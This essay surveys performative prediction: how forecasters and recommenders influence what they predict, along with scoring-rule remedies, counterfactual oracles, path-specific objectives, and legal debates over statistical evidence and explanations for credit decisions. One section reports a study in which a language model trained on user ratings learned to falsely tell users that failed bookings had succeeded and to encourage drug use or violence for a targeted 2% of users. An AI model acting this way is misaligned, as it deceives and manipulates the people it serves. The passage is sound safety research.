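*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that a system that should ignore its influence can still exploit it. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in an algorithm's input data that the algorithm itself causes. Such a shift can be good, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive to cause such a shift *hidden* if the shift would improve performance but the learner behaves as if it wouldn't. They worried that changing the training method could reveal the incentive even if the loss stayed the same.

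They built two very simple tests. In one, a model predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly 0 at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the next step easier to predict. A model passes if it doesn't make this trade.

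The other test is a game that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point to the current round's reward but takes a whole point off the next round's. The researchers set the agent to maximise only the current reward, so it should defect.

Plain learning algorithms passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added *population-based training*, a form of meta-learning (one learning process adjusting another). It runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often failed the tests. Each one still learned from a loss that counted only immediate results. But the outer process selected learners in the same way as the lender's head office, copying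 those that were doing well, and some were doing well because of their own earlier sacrifices.

Setting an agent to maximise only its immediate reward doesn't guarantee that it will learn to do so. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action brings, also failed the game in three of five runs shown in the paper, without any outer process. An agent that keeps cooperating mostly sees the rewards for cooperating after cooperation, while one that keeps defecting mostly sees the poor rewards for defecting after defection. This makes cooperation look better than it is in any single round.

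Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever topic it showed them and used the service more if they liked the top article. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests faster and further. Among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, those trained this way caused more change than equally accurate ones trained normally. The experiment shows that the choice of training method can affect how much a recommender changes its users, but it can't show that real recommenders change people, because the researchers built the drift into the simulation.

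As a remedy, they proposed *context swapping*, which rotates learners through separate copies of the environment. If the lender moved each forecasting model to a different branch every month, and a model made one branch's borrowers more predictable, the next model there would get the benefit. Swapping brought undesirable behaviour in the two tests down to near its normal level, with some exceptions for small populations, but it didn't work well in the recommender simulation. In a later rerun, swapping slowed learning at first, which reduced the drift, but eventually made the recommender more accurate and the drift larger.

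### Language models trained on ratings

In these experiments, a learner had to give something up now to benefit later. A chatbot that learns from users' ratings doesn't have to wait, because people read its reply before they rate it, so the rating already reflects any influence the reply had on them. By contrast, the outcomes in the lender's records are fixed before training compares any candidate models.

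Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when some users reward bad behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. Each round of training made replies that got a thumbs-up more likely and those that got a thumbs-down less likely.

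Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket for the user, but the booking system returned an error. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see what had happened, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. In a therapy setting, it learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when users wanted approval for them.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward such encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged them, but behaved appropriately with most others. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original, probably because nothing in the tests would set off the harmful replies.

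Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk people out of making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

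This is stronger evidence that training can reward manipulation than the earlier tests provided, because the model produced the harmful strategies without anyone programming them as options. But the researchers chose how the simulated users would respond, and they call one of their settings unrealistic. The experiments also did not show that longer horizons increase the harm. Conversations lasted one or two steps, and training over as many as ten was too unstable to increase it much. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew is some evidence that real users' ratings can also push a model towards flattery.

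### Choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts

In 2019 the computer scientist Abram Demski wrote *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story about a forecasting machine that everyone consults. The machine is supposed only to be accurate, but people act on its answers. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* quotes the story: "If it says stocks will rise, they'll rise." More than one answer to a question might then come true if the machine gave it, and the machine might tend to give answers that make the world more predictable.

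This story combines two separate possibilities. The first is that a machine makes self-fulfilling forecasts at all. The blog post *Predictors as Agents* argues that a powerful predictor whose output affects events must make such forecasts to be accurate. The machine doesn't have to seek influence to do this. Another post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, describes a forecaster that merely checks its answers for consistency. If forecasting X would cause X′, it changes the forecast to X′, works out what that would cause, and repeats this until the forecast and the result agree.

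The other possibility is that the machine picks whichever forecast gets the best score, which would amount to choosing the future. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example in which a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of a bank run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is p, the chance of a run becomes

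f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The forecast is honest if p = f(p), which happens at 10%, 60% and 90%. The table shows the expected squared error for these three forecasts and two others.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run that follows | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

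Squared error ranks a 10% chance of a run and a 90% chance equally, although the 90% chance is much worse for the bank's customers. A forecast of 100% gets the best score, even though it is false and close to the worst thing the newspaper could print.

Ordinary retraining, by contrast, would settle at 10% if it started below 60% and at 90% if it started above. Either forecast would be accurate. Retraining could still end in a likely bank run, but because of where it started rather than because it searched for that outcome.

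### Can a better score make forecasters honest?

Squared error is a *proper scoring rule*, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes. This assumes that the report doesn't affect the event. As *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out, McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, and most later work on scoring rules has kept it.

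Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper rule is safe without the assumption. For each such rule, there is a situation with exactly one honest forecast in which some other forecast scores better. And if the effect of forecasts on events varies smoothly and at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, unless it lies at an extreme such as 0% or 100%.

For squared error and a yes-or-no event, a short calculation shows how large the lie is. Writing f′(p) for how fast the event's probability changes as the forecast changes, the best-scoring forecast, if it isn't 0% or 100%, satisfies

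p − f(p) = f′(p) · (p − 0.5)

The optimal model overstated the difference between the two groups of borrowers. For both groups f′ was 0.1, so the best-scoring forecast of 75% was 2.5 points too high. The error grows with the forecaster's influence and with the forecast's distance from 50%, because outcomes near 0% or 100% are easier to predict.

For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as desired, if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. These rules are hard to use because the penalty for a small error must vary enormously with the forecast. A human expert might lose millions of dollars for a mistake near two-thirds and a few cents for the same mistake near one-half. The rules also favour either the lowest or the highest honest forecast, so a forecaster could still have a strong reason to choose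 the 90% chance of a bank run. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the model and describes a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate yes-or-no events. Oesterheld and colleagues also consider changing the training instead of the score. Training that holds the outcome fixed while improving the forecast, as ordinary retraining does, leads to honest forecasts and doesn't select among them for any purpose.

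This gives a different view of the stable forecasts in the section on performative prediction. Kehrenberg and colleagues say that the performatively optimal model is typically more desirable than a stable one because it has the lowest risk. That makes sense if low risk is the goal, but stability is better if a deployer wants honest information from a system that has no reason to steer people. An honest forecast can still do harm, as with the lender's stable forecast of 50%.

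### Forecasts that nobody reads

Another approach is to score a forecaster only when it can't have had any influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a *counterfactual oracle*, a question-answering system that chooses each answer as if nobody would ever read it. (They also propose an oracle that can transmit only a small amount of information, which limits what it could do to its readers.)

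*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a counterfactual version in which people usually see the answer, but a separate mechanism occasionally erases it before anybody does. The system's score depends only on those occasions. The newspaper could, for example, seal one forecast in a hundred and later check whether the bank had a run. The system would gain nothing by causing a run with a frightening forecast, because forecasts that readers see don't affect its score. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a diagram in which no path leads from the actual world to the system's reward.

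The design suits warnings. Suppose a system predicts a flood, the town strengthens its banks and no flood comes. An ordinary accuracy score would count the warning as a mistake and could teach the system not to warn people. A score based on unread forecasts would avoid this, because the correct answer is what would have happened without the warning. That outcome is like baseline risk, which a hospital can estimate from patients it didn't treat.

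It also has the same drawbacks. Somebody has to withhold forecasts at random, which is harmless for most questions but hard to defend for a flood warning. If only one forecast in a hundred counts, learning takes about a hundred times as many questions. The published number may also be wrong once people have read it. If the chance of a run on the bank is 15% without a forecast, publishing 15% would reduce the chance to 12.5%. That error is small, but in a town that always acts on flood warnings, a forecast that would be correct if nobody read it could be far from what happens once it is published.

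### Removing one route to the reward

A recommender has to show its recommendations to the people it serves, so it can influence them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a method that lets a system act on the world but gives it no credit for certain effects, in order to protect what the paper calls *delicate* parts of the world. These are parts that are easy to manipulate and for which it is hard to say what a good state would be, such as people's political beliefs. A designer who rewarded a recommender for giving people the right beliefs would first have to decide which beliefs were right.

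The method starts with a diagram of what affects what. A system has an incentive to control something if its action can affect that thing and, through it, the reward. To test for such an incentive, *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) suggests imagining that the system could set that one thing separately, leaving its other effects alone, and checking whether the choice would matter for its goal. Farquhar and colleagues cut the route through the delicate part. If U is the total reward, Z the delicate part and a the action, then training maximises

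the expected value of U if the system does a, but Z develops as it would have under a default action

In the news app, Z is what people like, and the simplest default is to assume it doesn't change. Under that assumption, gossip gets 40 clicks in each week, or 80 in total, against 100 for sport. The system therefore shows sport, although gossip would actually have received 110 clicks.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the behaviour with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the quick route, which is worth 10 points. The long route is worth 1 point. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the quick route. With the path-specific objective, the agent plans as if the person will stay put, so pushing gains nothing and it takes the long route. The agent still has no reason to protect the person, and if they fall in for some other reason,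 it takes the quick route.

In a rerun of Krueger and colleagues' recommender simulation, the method reduced the change in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy. It didn't stop the change, because these users became more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations had some effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition, *stability* (unrelated to performative stability), which requires that side effects nobody is aiming for are unlikely to be bad. They have no general way to prove that this condition holds. Experiments usually can't identify these effects over more than one step, so designers have to rely on simulations or further assumptions about causes.

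### Motives and uncounted harm

Suppose the article that already interests someone most is also one that would radicalise them. A recommender with a path-specific objective isn't rewarded for radicalising anybody, but it may still show the article because the person is likely to click on it. Adding a penalty for extreme views would count the harm, but it would also reward the recommender for influencing people's politics, and whoever defined "extreme" would decide in which direction.

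Which of the two risks is more serious depends on the outcome. Loan defaults and deaths are fairly easy to define and hard to fake, so a lender or hospital can often gain more than it risks by including them in the objective. Satisfaction and political opinion are worse candidates, because a system can change what people report or believe without benefiting them. It seems safer to leave effects on these out of training and have people measure them separately.

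Even that separation can fail if a company measures users' satisfaction after each update and keeps the updates that score best. The company is then selecting among deployed versions, much like the lender's head office, and this selection can reward steering people even if the training algorithm does not.

### The company's own power to steer

Companies often deliberately choose models by live experiments. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) contrasts this with training a model on a platform's stored data. The results of live experiments include a model's effects on people, so they can favour a recommender that makes viewers more predictable or exploits their weakness for addictive videos. Whether steering viewers is worthwhile for the platform depends on how much it can change their behaviour.

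*Performative power* measures this ability. Let z(u) be the data about person u under the company's current system, and z_f(u) the data if the company took action f instead. Then

P = the largest value, over the available actions f, of the average expected distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

In the lender example, z is a borrower's chance of default. At the stable forecast, every borrower's chance is 50%, and the lender can move it as low as 20% or as high as 80%, so P is 0.3. The definition covers improvements as well as harm, and it doesn't depend on the company's goals.

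Hardt and colleagues prove that the most a company can gain by taking its influence into account, compared with ordinary training on existing data, is proportional to its performative power, P. A company with no performative power can only adapt to people as they are, like a small farmer who has to accept the market price of wheat. In their economic model, a monopoly has the most power, and being able to treat each person differently adds to that power. Two companies that offer perfect substitutes have none, because people can switch. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Morgenstern noticed in 1928 that a monopoly's forecast affects events differently from one of several competing forecasts.

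Performative power can be measured from outside a company, unlike most distribution maps. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured it for online search, using a browser extension that sometimes rearranged the results page before the user saw it, choosing the arrangement at random for each search. Over five months, 85 volunteers made 56,971 clicks, of which the researchers analysed 45,625. Almost 99% were on Google.

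| Change to the page | Loss of clicks for the result affected |
|---|---|
| Top result moves down one place | 44% (from 43% of searches to 24%) |
| Top result moves down two places | More than 50% |
| Second result moves down one place | 39% |
| Top result moves down one place, with adverts and shopping boxes added | 66% |

The last row covers only the about 3% of searches for which Google showed a shopping box. The extension couldn't add anything to a page, so the researchers hid the adverts and boxes for some searches and compared those with searches where they remained.

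In every arrangement, the first result got the most clicks on average. Clicks alone could therefore support several different rankings if a search engine used nothing else to judge them. Google's usual order still seemed to reflect relevance, since its top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when the extension moved them there.

The researchers had contacted the volunteers personally, so the volunteers may not be typical users. However, the European Commission had reported an effect of similar size for a two-place drop in the UK. It was investigating Google for moving rival price-comparison sites down the page while displaying its own service prominently. In 2017 the Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

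Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a rough calculation of what the experiment could mean for such a rival. Suppose 80% of its visitors from search engines come through Google, and 70% of those arrive when the site is in one of the top two places. Take the 66% loss and reduce it by a fifth to allow for the second place having less to lose. Google could then influence

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 30%

of the site's search traffic. The inputs other than the 66% are mostly assumptions, but an investigator could replace them with real traffic data. The result measures how far Google could redirect people's clicks, and an investigator would need other evidence to establish why it did so or whether the people who clicked were worse off.

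## Why an accurate decision may still lack justification

Suppose the lender fixes everything that has gone wrong so far. Its labels are complete, its forecasts don't change who defaults, and nobody games its rules. It refuses an applicant because her chance of default is 60%, and 60% of applicants like her really do default. She can still object in three ways:

- *Evidence:* facts about people like her don't show that she would default.
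- *Relevance:* the lender counted something against her that it ought to ignore, such as her postcode.
- *Procedure:* the lender didn't tell her its reason or give her a chance to dispute it.

The lender's model has the same risk whether or not these objections are sound. As the first section noted, average loss doesn't depend on which features a model relies on. It also doesn't depend on whether applicants can see and correct their records.

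### Ninety-nine guilty prisoners out of a hundred

Philosophers of law test the objection about evidence on an extreme case. A hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack a guard. The other prisoner knew nothing of the plan and took no part, but nobody can tell which one he was. The state picks one of the hundred at random and puts him on trial. In *Reasonable Doubt and Permissive Inference*, Nesson (1979) asked why a court would throw out a case like this when it lets juries decide others that depend on self-serving testimony.

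The court could set its threshold as the lender does, by comparing how bad the two possible errors are. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the court should convict whenever the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. The probability that the prisoner is guilty is 99%, so the court should convict him. That probability may be higher than in many trials that depend on an eyewitness. Yet many people think it would be wrong to convict him.

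Smith, in *Against Legal Probabilism*, defends their view with a short argument. His own example is a looted shop, where 100 people carried out televisions and only one had paid, but the argument also fits the yard:

1. Suppose the court may convict this prisoner on the headcount alone.
2. The evidence against the other 99 is exactly the same, and convicting only some of them would be arbitrary. So the court may convict all 100.
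3. But convicting all 100 means knowingly convicting an innocent man, which the court may not do.
4. So the court may not convict this prisoner.

A defender of thresholds will probably attack the third step. If a court convicts 1,000 people in separate trials, and each is 99% likely to be guilty, it should expect about ten of them to be innocent, yet nobody wants to close the courts because of this. Smith replies that running a risk of mistakes is different from convicting a group that is certain to include an innocent person. He compares convicting such a group to framing an innocent man to calm a frightened city, which most people reject even if it would do a lot of good.

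Treating wrongful convictions as even worse doesn't solve the problem. If they were 100 times as bad as wrongful acquittals, the threshold would be just over 99% and the prisoner would go free. But the court would still convict in a yard where 999 out of 1,000 prisoners had joined the attack.

Smith acknowledges that his argument applies only when the same evidence counts against everyone in a group and at least one of them must be innocent. It also seems to depend on how bad it is to punish an innocent person. The lender can be sure that some applicants it refuses would have repaid, but few people would conclude that it has to lend to all of them.

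### What the headcount lacks

Other philosophers have looked for a defect in the evidence itself. Smith lists four proposals:

- *Knowledge:* the court doesn't know that this prisoner took part, even if he did.
- *Sensitivity:* if he were innocent, the headcount would be exactly the same, whereas a guard who had watched the attack probably wouldn't have named him.
- *Safety:* the court could easily have been wrong, because the state could just as easily have picked the innocent prisoner.
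- *Normic support:* if he turns out to be innocent, the headcount needs no explaining, since one prisoner had to be. If a guard had named him, something would have to explain the mistake, such as bad light or a lie.

Average loss doesn't measure these differences. A court that gives every prisoner in the yard a 99% chance of guilt has an expected squared error of 0.0099. A witness who is right 99% of the time and always claims to be 99% sure has the same expected error.

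It is less clear why a court should care about any of the four properties. Smith describes a thought experiment by Enoch, Fisher and Spectre in which parents choose the justice system their children will live under. One system insists on a property like knowledge or sensitivity, and the other makes fewer mistakes. Choosing the first seems to show an irrational attachment to that property, since the children would live under a system that makes more mistakes.

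Enoch and colleagues suggest deterrence as a more practical reason. If courts convict prisoners based on how many joined the attack, a prisoner who stays out is as likely to be convicted as one who joins in, so the law gives him no reason to stay out. Smith finds such arguments speculative. Still, the same worry applies to credit scores, because a score that depends entirely on whether an applicant's neighbours repay their loans gives her no reason to repay her own.

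Sceptics reply that all evidence is ultimately statistical, since we trust eyewitnesses only because people who say they saw something are usually right. *Rehabilitating Statistical Evidence* (Ross, 2021) makes a narrower version of this case using DNA. A match between a suspect's DNA and a crime scene sample counts against the suspect because few other people would match. Ross classes this as statistical evidence and shows that legal systems have no general ban on deciding cases by statistics alone. He thinks courts should judge each use of statistics separately. They might convict on DNA but not in some of the philosophers' examples, and they shouldn't convict a woman of stealing a games console just because women commit 99.9% of such thefts.

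Ross also points out that an individual can simply believe that the prisoner is probably guilty, while a court has to convict or acquit. A lender has more options than a court, since it can offer a smaller loan or ask for more information.

The sceptics seem right that evidence isn't defective just because it's statistical. But statistical evidence can be sensitive to what the suspect did. If he hadn't left the blood, the DNA test would almost certainly have come back negative, whereas the headcount would be the same whatever he did.

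Schauer (2021), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, argues that the yard case isn't a paradox, because a prosecutor has to charge somebody with a specific act. If the charge is inflicting one particular knife wound, a prisoner picked at random has a 1% chance of being guilty. This may resolve the puzzle for courts, but risk scores work as the puzzle does. They start with a person and estimate the chance that she will do something of a general kind, such as miss a payment or commit a crime.

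They are also much less certain than the headcount. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* puts the AUC of a typical deployed model at 0.7 to 0.8, and asks how accurate a model must be before a child-protection agency may rely on it when separating families. It gives no number, which seems right because whether the agency may rely on a prediction depends on how it uses the prediction as well as on how accurate the prediction is.

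People who dislike such scores often ask institutions to judge them as individuals. The chapter gives the example of a skilled driver who pays more for insurance because she owns a red sports car. Even if the insurer puts a device in her car to record how she brakes, it still has to compare her with other drivers who brake the same way. Her complaint makes more sense as a demand that the insurer consider more of the relevant facts, which leaves open which facts are relevant.

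### Credit scores and car insurance

American car insurers began using credit scores to set prices in the early 1990s, and some drivers' premiums doubled. Kiviat's *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019) examines the resulting dispute using more than 6,600 pages of documents and 28 hours of recordings. US insurance law generally treats a price difference as fair if it matches a difference in expected costs. Within a few years, most regulators accepted that credit scores predicted insurance claims, which the industry thought should have settled the matter. Congress still held five hearings, at least 17 states opened full investigations, and state legislatures passed dozens of laws restricting the use of the scores.

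Policymakers wanted to know why the scores worked. The industry suggested that people who are careless with debts are also careless drivers. But the scores predicted claims, which aren't the same as accidents, and in 2009 the insurance commissioner of Arkansas suggested that a well-off driver can pay for a $400 repair herself, while someone on the minimum wage has to claim. Either theory would explain the correlation, but if the commissioner was right, insurers were charging people more for being poor, not for being careless. An actuary who had written an industry-funded report objected that nobody can prove why any risk factor works. He said that past accidents don't cause future ones either, yet insurers have always used past accidents as a risk factor.

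Policymakers also asked why people had low scores. Some had fallen ill or lost their jobs, and others had lenders who failed to report how much they owed. A Michigan legislator described his grandparents, who paid cash for everything and so had little credit history. Under a model law that 29 states adopted at least in part, insurers should make exceptions for events such as serious illness, divorce and the death of a close relative. They should also count several mortgage inquiries within 30 days as one, because comparing lenders is sensible.

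Such exceptions can make predictions better or worse. Suppose 100 drivers have the same low score, 50 because they overspent and 50 because they lost their jobs, and ten of the 100 will make a claim. If the overspenders make eight of those claims, separating the two groups improves the predictions. If each group makes five, separating them doesn't improve the predictions, and other customers have to pay for a discount for the drivers who lost their jobs. Accuracy and relevance conflict only in the second case, and a lower loss can't show which should take priority.

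Insurers used this conflict to their advantage. When polls suggested that Oregon voters would ban the scores in 2006, they spent $5 million on publicity and argued that people with good credit shouldn't have to subsidise people with bad credit. Only two bans have passed after a long legislative debate. Kiviat notes that policymakers readily excused people's bad luck but hardly questioned the discounts that others owed to good luck.

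Ordinary people make similar distinctions. In *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, Kiviat (2021) surveyed 1,095 US adults about 16 kinds of data a car insurer might use and 16 a lender might use. Kiviat told respondents that the companies had found every kind to be predictive, but they still rated some as fair and others as unfair. In explaining their answers, respondents asked whether the data had a logical connection to the outcome and whether using it lumped together people who deserved different treatment.

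Both studies are about what people accept as a reason, and people can be wrong. Kiviat mentions that employers could once defend paying married men more by saying they had families to support. The textbook chapter considers two principles that might be firmer. One is that decisions shouldn't use characteristics nobody can change, such as country of birth, because people then can't improve their chances. The other is that decisions shouldn't use misfortunes, because that holds people responsible for things they didn't do. But almost everything a lender might use, including income, depends partly on luck, so a strict version of the second principle would leave the lender with very little information to use.

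### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Accuracy does not narrow down the acceptable reasons for a decision, because models with the same error can make decisions that rest on different reasons. In the chapter's example, a coach picks runners by the colour of their shoes. The only supplier makes small sizes in red and large sizes in blue, and runners with bigger feet happen to be faster. Picking by colour therefore gives the same team as picking by shoe size, and no test on these runners can separate the two rules. The rules would pick different teams once a second supplier opened.

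Researchers call a learning problem *underspecified* when the data and the loss don't determine which of several models training should return. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same medical-image model repeatedly, changing only the random numbers it started from (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). The models performed about equally well on ordinary test images, but their performance differed on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

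Equally accurate models can also disagree about people who are well represented in the data, which is known as *model multiplicity*. Suppose the lender has records of 1,000 loans and knows two facts about each borrower.

| Late payments | Moved home recently | Borrowers | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 400 | 20 |
| Yes | No | 100 | 50 |
| No | Yes | 100 | 50 |
| Yes | Yes | 400 | 240 |

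One model predicts default for everybody with late payments, and another predicts it for everybody who moved recently. Each is wrong about 280 people, and no rule based on these two facts does better. But the two models give opposite predictions for the 200 people in the middle rows. A third model, which uses both facts and gives all 200 a 50% chance of default, would have a lower squared loss. If the lender had money for only 100 of them, it would still need another way to choose.

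Models with similar accuracy can disagree on many real cases. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) found that, for a dataset of criminal defendants in Florida, the choice among models at most about 1% less accurate than the best one could change the prediction for 44% of people. This strengthens the objection about evidence, because a refused applicant may be able to point to an equally accurate model that would have accepted her.

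Multiplicity also lets the lender choose between equally accurate models. If late payments predict default as well as moving home does, the lender can ignore moves without losing accuracy. The chapter discusses the view that a deployer in this position has a moral obligation to choose the model that leaves people more room to improve their chances. I find this persuasive, but somebody has to look for the alternative, because training returns only one model.

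### Legal duties to give reasons

Drivers learned that insurers were using credit reports to set prices because US law requires companies to tell people when a credit report has counted against them. Without those notices, the argument over whether credit is relevant to insurance might never have started.

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress passed in 1974 and extended in 1976, also requires a lender that refuses an application to give its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Under Regulation B, which puts the Act into effect, a lender can't just tell the applicant that her score was too low. It must give the reasons it used, though it doesn't have to explain why they matter.

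Even with a simple scorecard, the "main reason" can be ambiguous. Suppose the lender adds up points for two features and accepts anyone who scores at least 40.

| | Payment history | Age of accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Average of people who only just passed | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| Average of all applicants | 24 | 25 | 49 |

The applicant lost most of her points on payment history when compared with people who only just passed, but on the age of her accounts when compared with all applicants. The official commentary on Regulation B allows either comparison, so the lender could truthfully name either feature first.

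The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. It gives people who are seriously affected by a fully automated decision a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". They can usually also contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, expected the law to create a right to explanation, but lawyers disagreed for years about whether it did.

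The EU Court of Justice settled much of the disagreement on 27 February 2025, in a case about the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she had a right to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person can see.

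Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions in which a human also takes part. If a deployer relies on a high-risk AI system, such as one for credit scoring or hiring, and the decision significantly harms someone, that person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026). The new date for the kinds of system that Article 86 covers is 2 December 2027. People probably can't rely on the article before then, because it depends on the Act's definition of a high-risk system.

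These laws require a reason, but it doesn't have to be a good one. A lender could satisfy them by truthfully telling an applicant that it refused her because she had moved house, provided this didn't break another law, such as a ban on discrimination. Knowing the reason lets her find mistakes and object. In one case in the textbook chapter, software decided how much home care disabled people should get, based partly on whether they had foot problems. An assessor recorded that a patient had none, because the patient was an amputee. Anyone who saw that answer could spot the error, but this helps the patient only if somebody has the authority to change the decision. Disclosure can also help people game a rule, as an earlier section explained.

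### Building reasons into training

A developer can try to exclude bad reasons in advance, most simply by barring certain features. *Credit Scoring in the United States* (Kiviat, 2019) describes a points system that gave applicants 7 points for being white, 4 for being Hispanic and none for being Black. Barring race ended such rules, but a model without race can still use other features correlated with it. Many states bar race and income from insurance scores. Kiviat calls those restrictions essentially symbolic, because insurers said they didn't collect the information anyway and their models could pick up its effects from other data.

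Another method is a *monotonic constraint*, which allows a feature to push predictions in only one direction. For the lender, it could require that

f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x ≤ x′

so that extra late payments never lower the predicted risk. In the five loan records from the first section, the borrower with two late payments defaulted and the one with three repaid. A model flexible enough to fit every record would predict certain default after two late payments and certain repayment after three, with an empirical risk of zero. The best model that obeys the constraint predicts 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 for the five borrowers, with an empirical risk of 0.1. Few lenders would want to defend the first model to an applicant with two late payments, and the second would probably also do better on new applicants.

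The constraint is less helpful when the data are misleading. If the developers of the pneumonia model had required that asthma never lower a patient's predicted risk, training would probably have set the effect of asthma to about zero. This has the same drawback as removing the effect by hand (see the section on labels).

Developers can also add a penalty to the loss for relying on the wrong features. Andrew Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) do this in *Right for the Right Reasons*. A simplified version for a lender that wants to discourage the use of postcodes would minimise

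average loss + λ · average of (slope of f with respect to the postcode feature)²

The slope measures how much the prediction changes when the postcode feature changes a little, and λ sets the weight of the penalty on that slope. If the model is f = w·(late payments) + v·(postcode feature), the slope is v for everybody, and the penalty is λv².

A penalty is a strange way to treat an unacceptable reason, because the model can still use the postcode whenever that reduces the error enough. A larger λ reduces the postcode's effect but may not remove it. If the lender thinks postcodes shouldn't count at all, it should exclude them and then check for other features that can stand in for them.

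All three methods require someone to know in advance which reasons are bad. Doshi-Velez and Kim doubt that anyone could list everything that might make a credit model discriminatory, so they also want people to be able to inspect the model's reasoning.

### Explanations added afterwards

Many models are too complicated to inspect directly, so developers often add an explanation after training. It might list the features that most affected a prediction, show similar past cases or describe a change that would have reversed the decision.

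An explanation of a decision can be true and still not show that the decision was justified. In *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI*, Kasirzadeh (2019) imagines Nora, a qualified job applicant whom an algorithm rejects. She might learn that a candidate with a very similar CV got the job because he had stayed longer with previous employers, and then ask why this matters. The answer could be that replacing staff is expensive, so the company defined a good employee as one who stays a long time. An explanation based only on Nora's features leaves out that choice, which may be what she most wants to dispute.

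Explanations can also be misleading. Lipton asks how anyone could prove that an explanation is correct rather than merely soothing. He argues that for people to contest decisions, explanations must make falsifiable claims, and there must be a way to change a decision if those claims are false. Choosing a simpler model doesn't remove the problem. Lipton points out that a linear model can associate flu vaccination with a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether it also includes facts such as old age. This may happen because people at high risk are more likely to get vaccinated. An applicant who saw the weights of such a model could easily mistake them for causes.

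Lipton argues that people want interpretable models because test scores miss some real-world consequences. Doshi-Velez and Kim similarly trace the demand to *incompleteness* in how developers formalise the problem. They distinguish this from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate by how much. Incompleteness means that the calculation leaves out something important, such as whether patients will keep taking the cholesterol treatments a medical system chooses. An explanation gives a person a chance to notice what is missing. Sorting mail by postal code doesn't need an explanation, because the task is well understood.

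The diagnosis fits the objection about relevance well, since researchers could question the asthma rule only because they could read it. It fits the objection about procedure less well, because even if the lender's objective were complete, a refused applicant couldn't know that and could still reasonably ask to check the record the lender used.

Defenders of opaque models can reply that this holds the models to a higher standard than people. Lipton observes that people also explain their decisions afterwards, and that their explanations probably don't describe how the brain reached the decision. A loan officer might refuse an applicant because of her accent but sincerely believe the reason was her debts.

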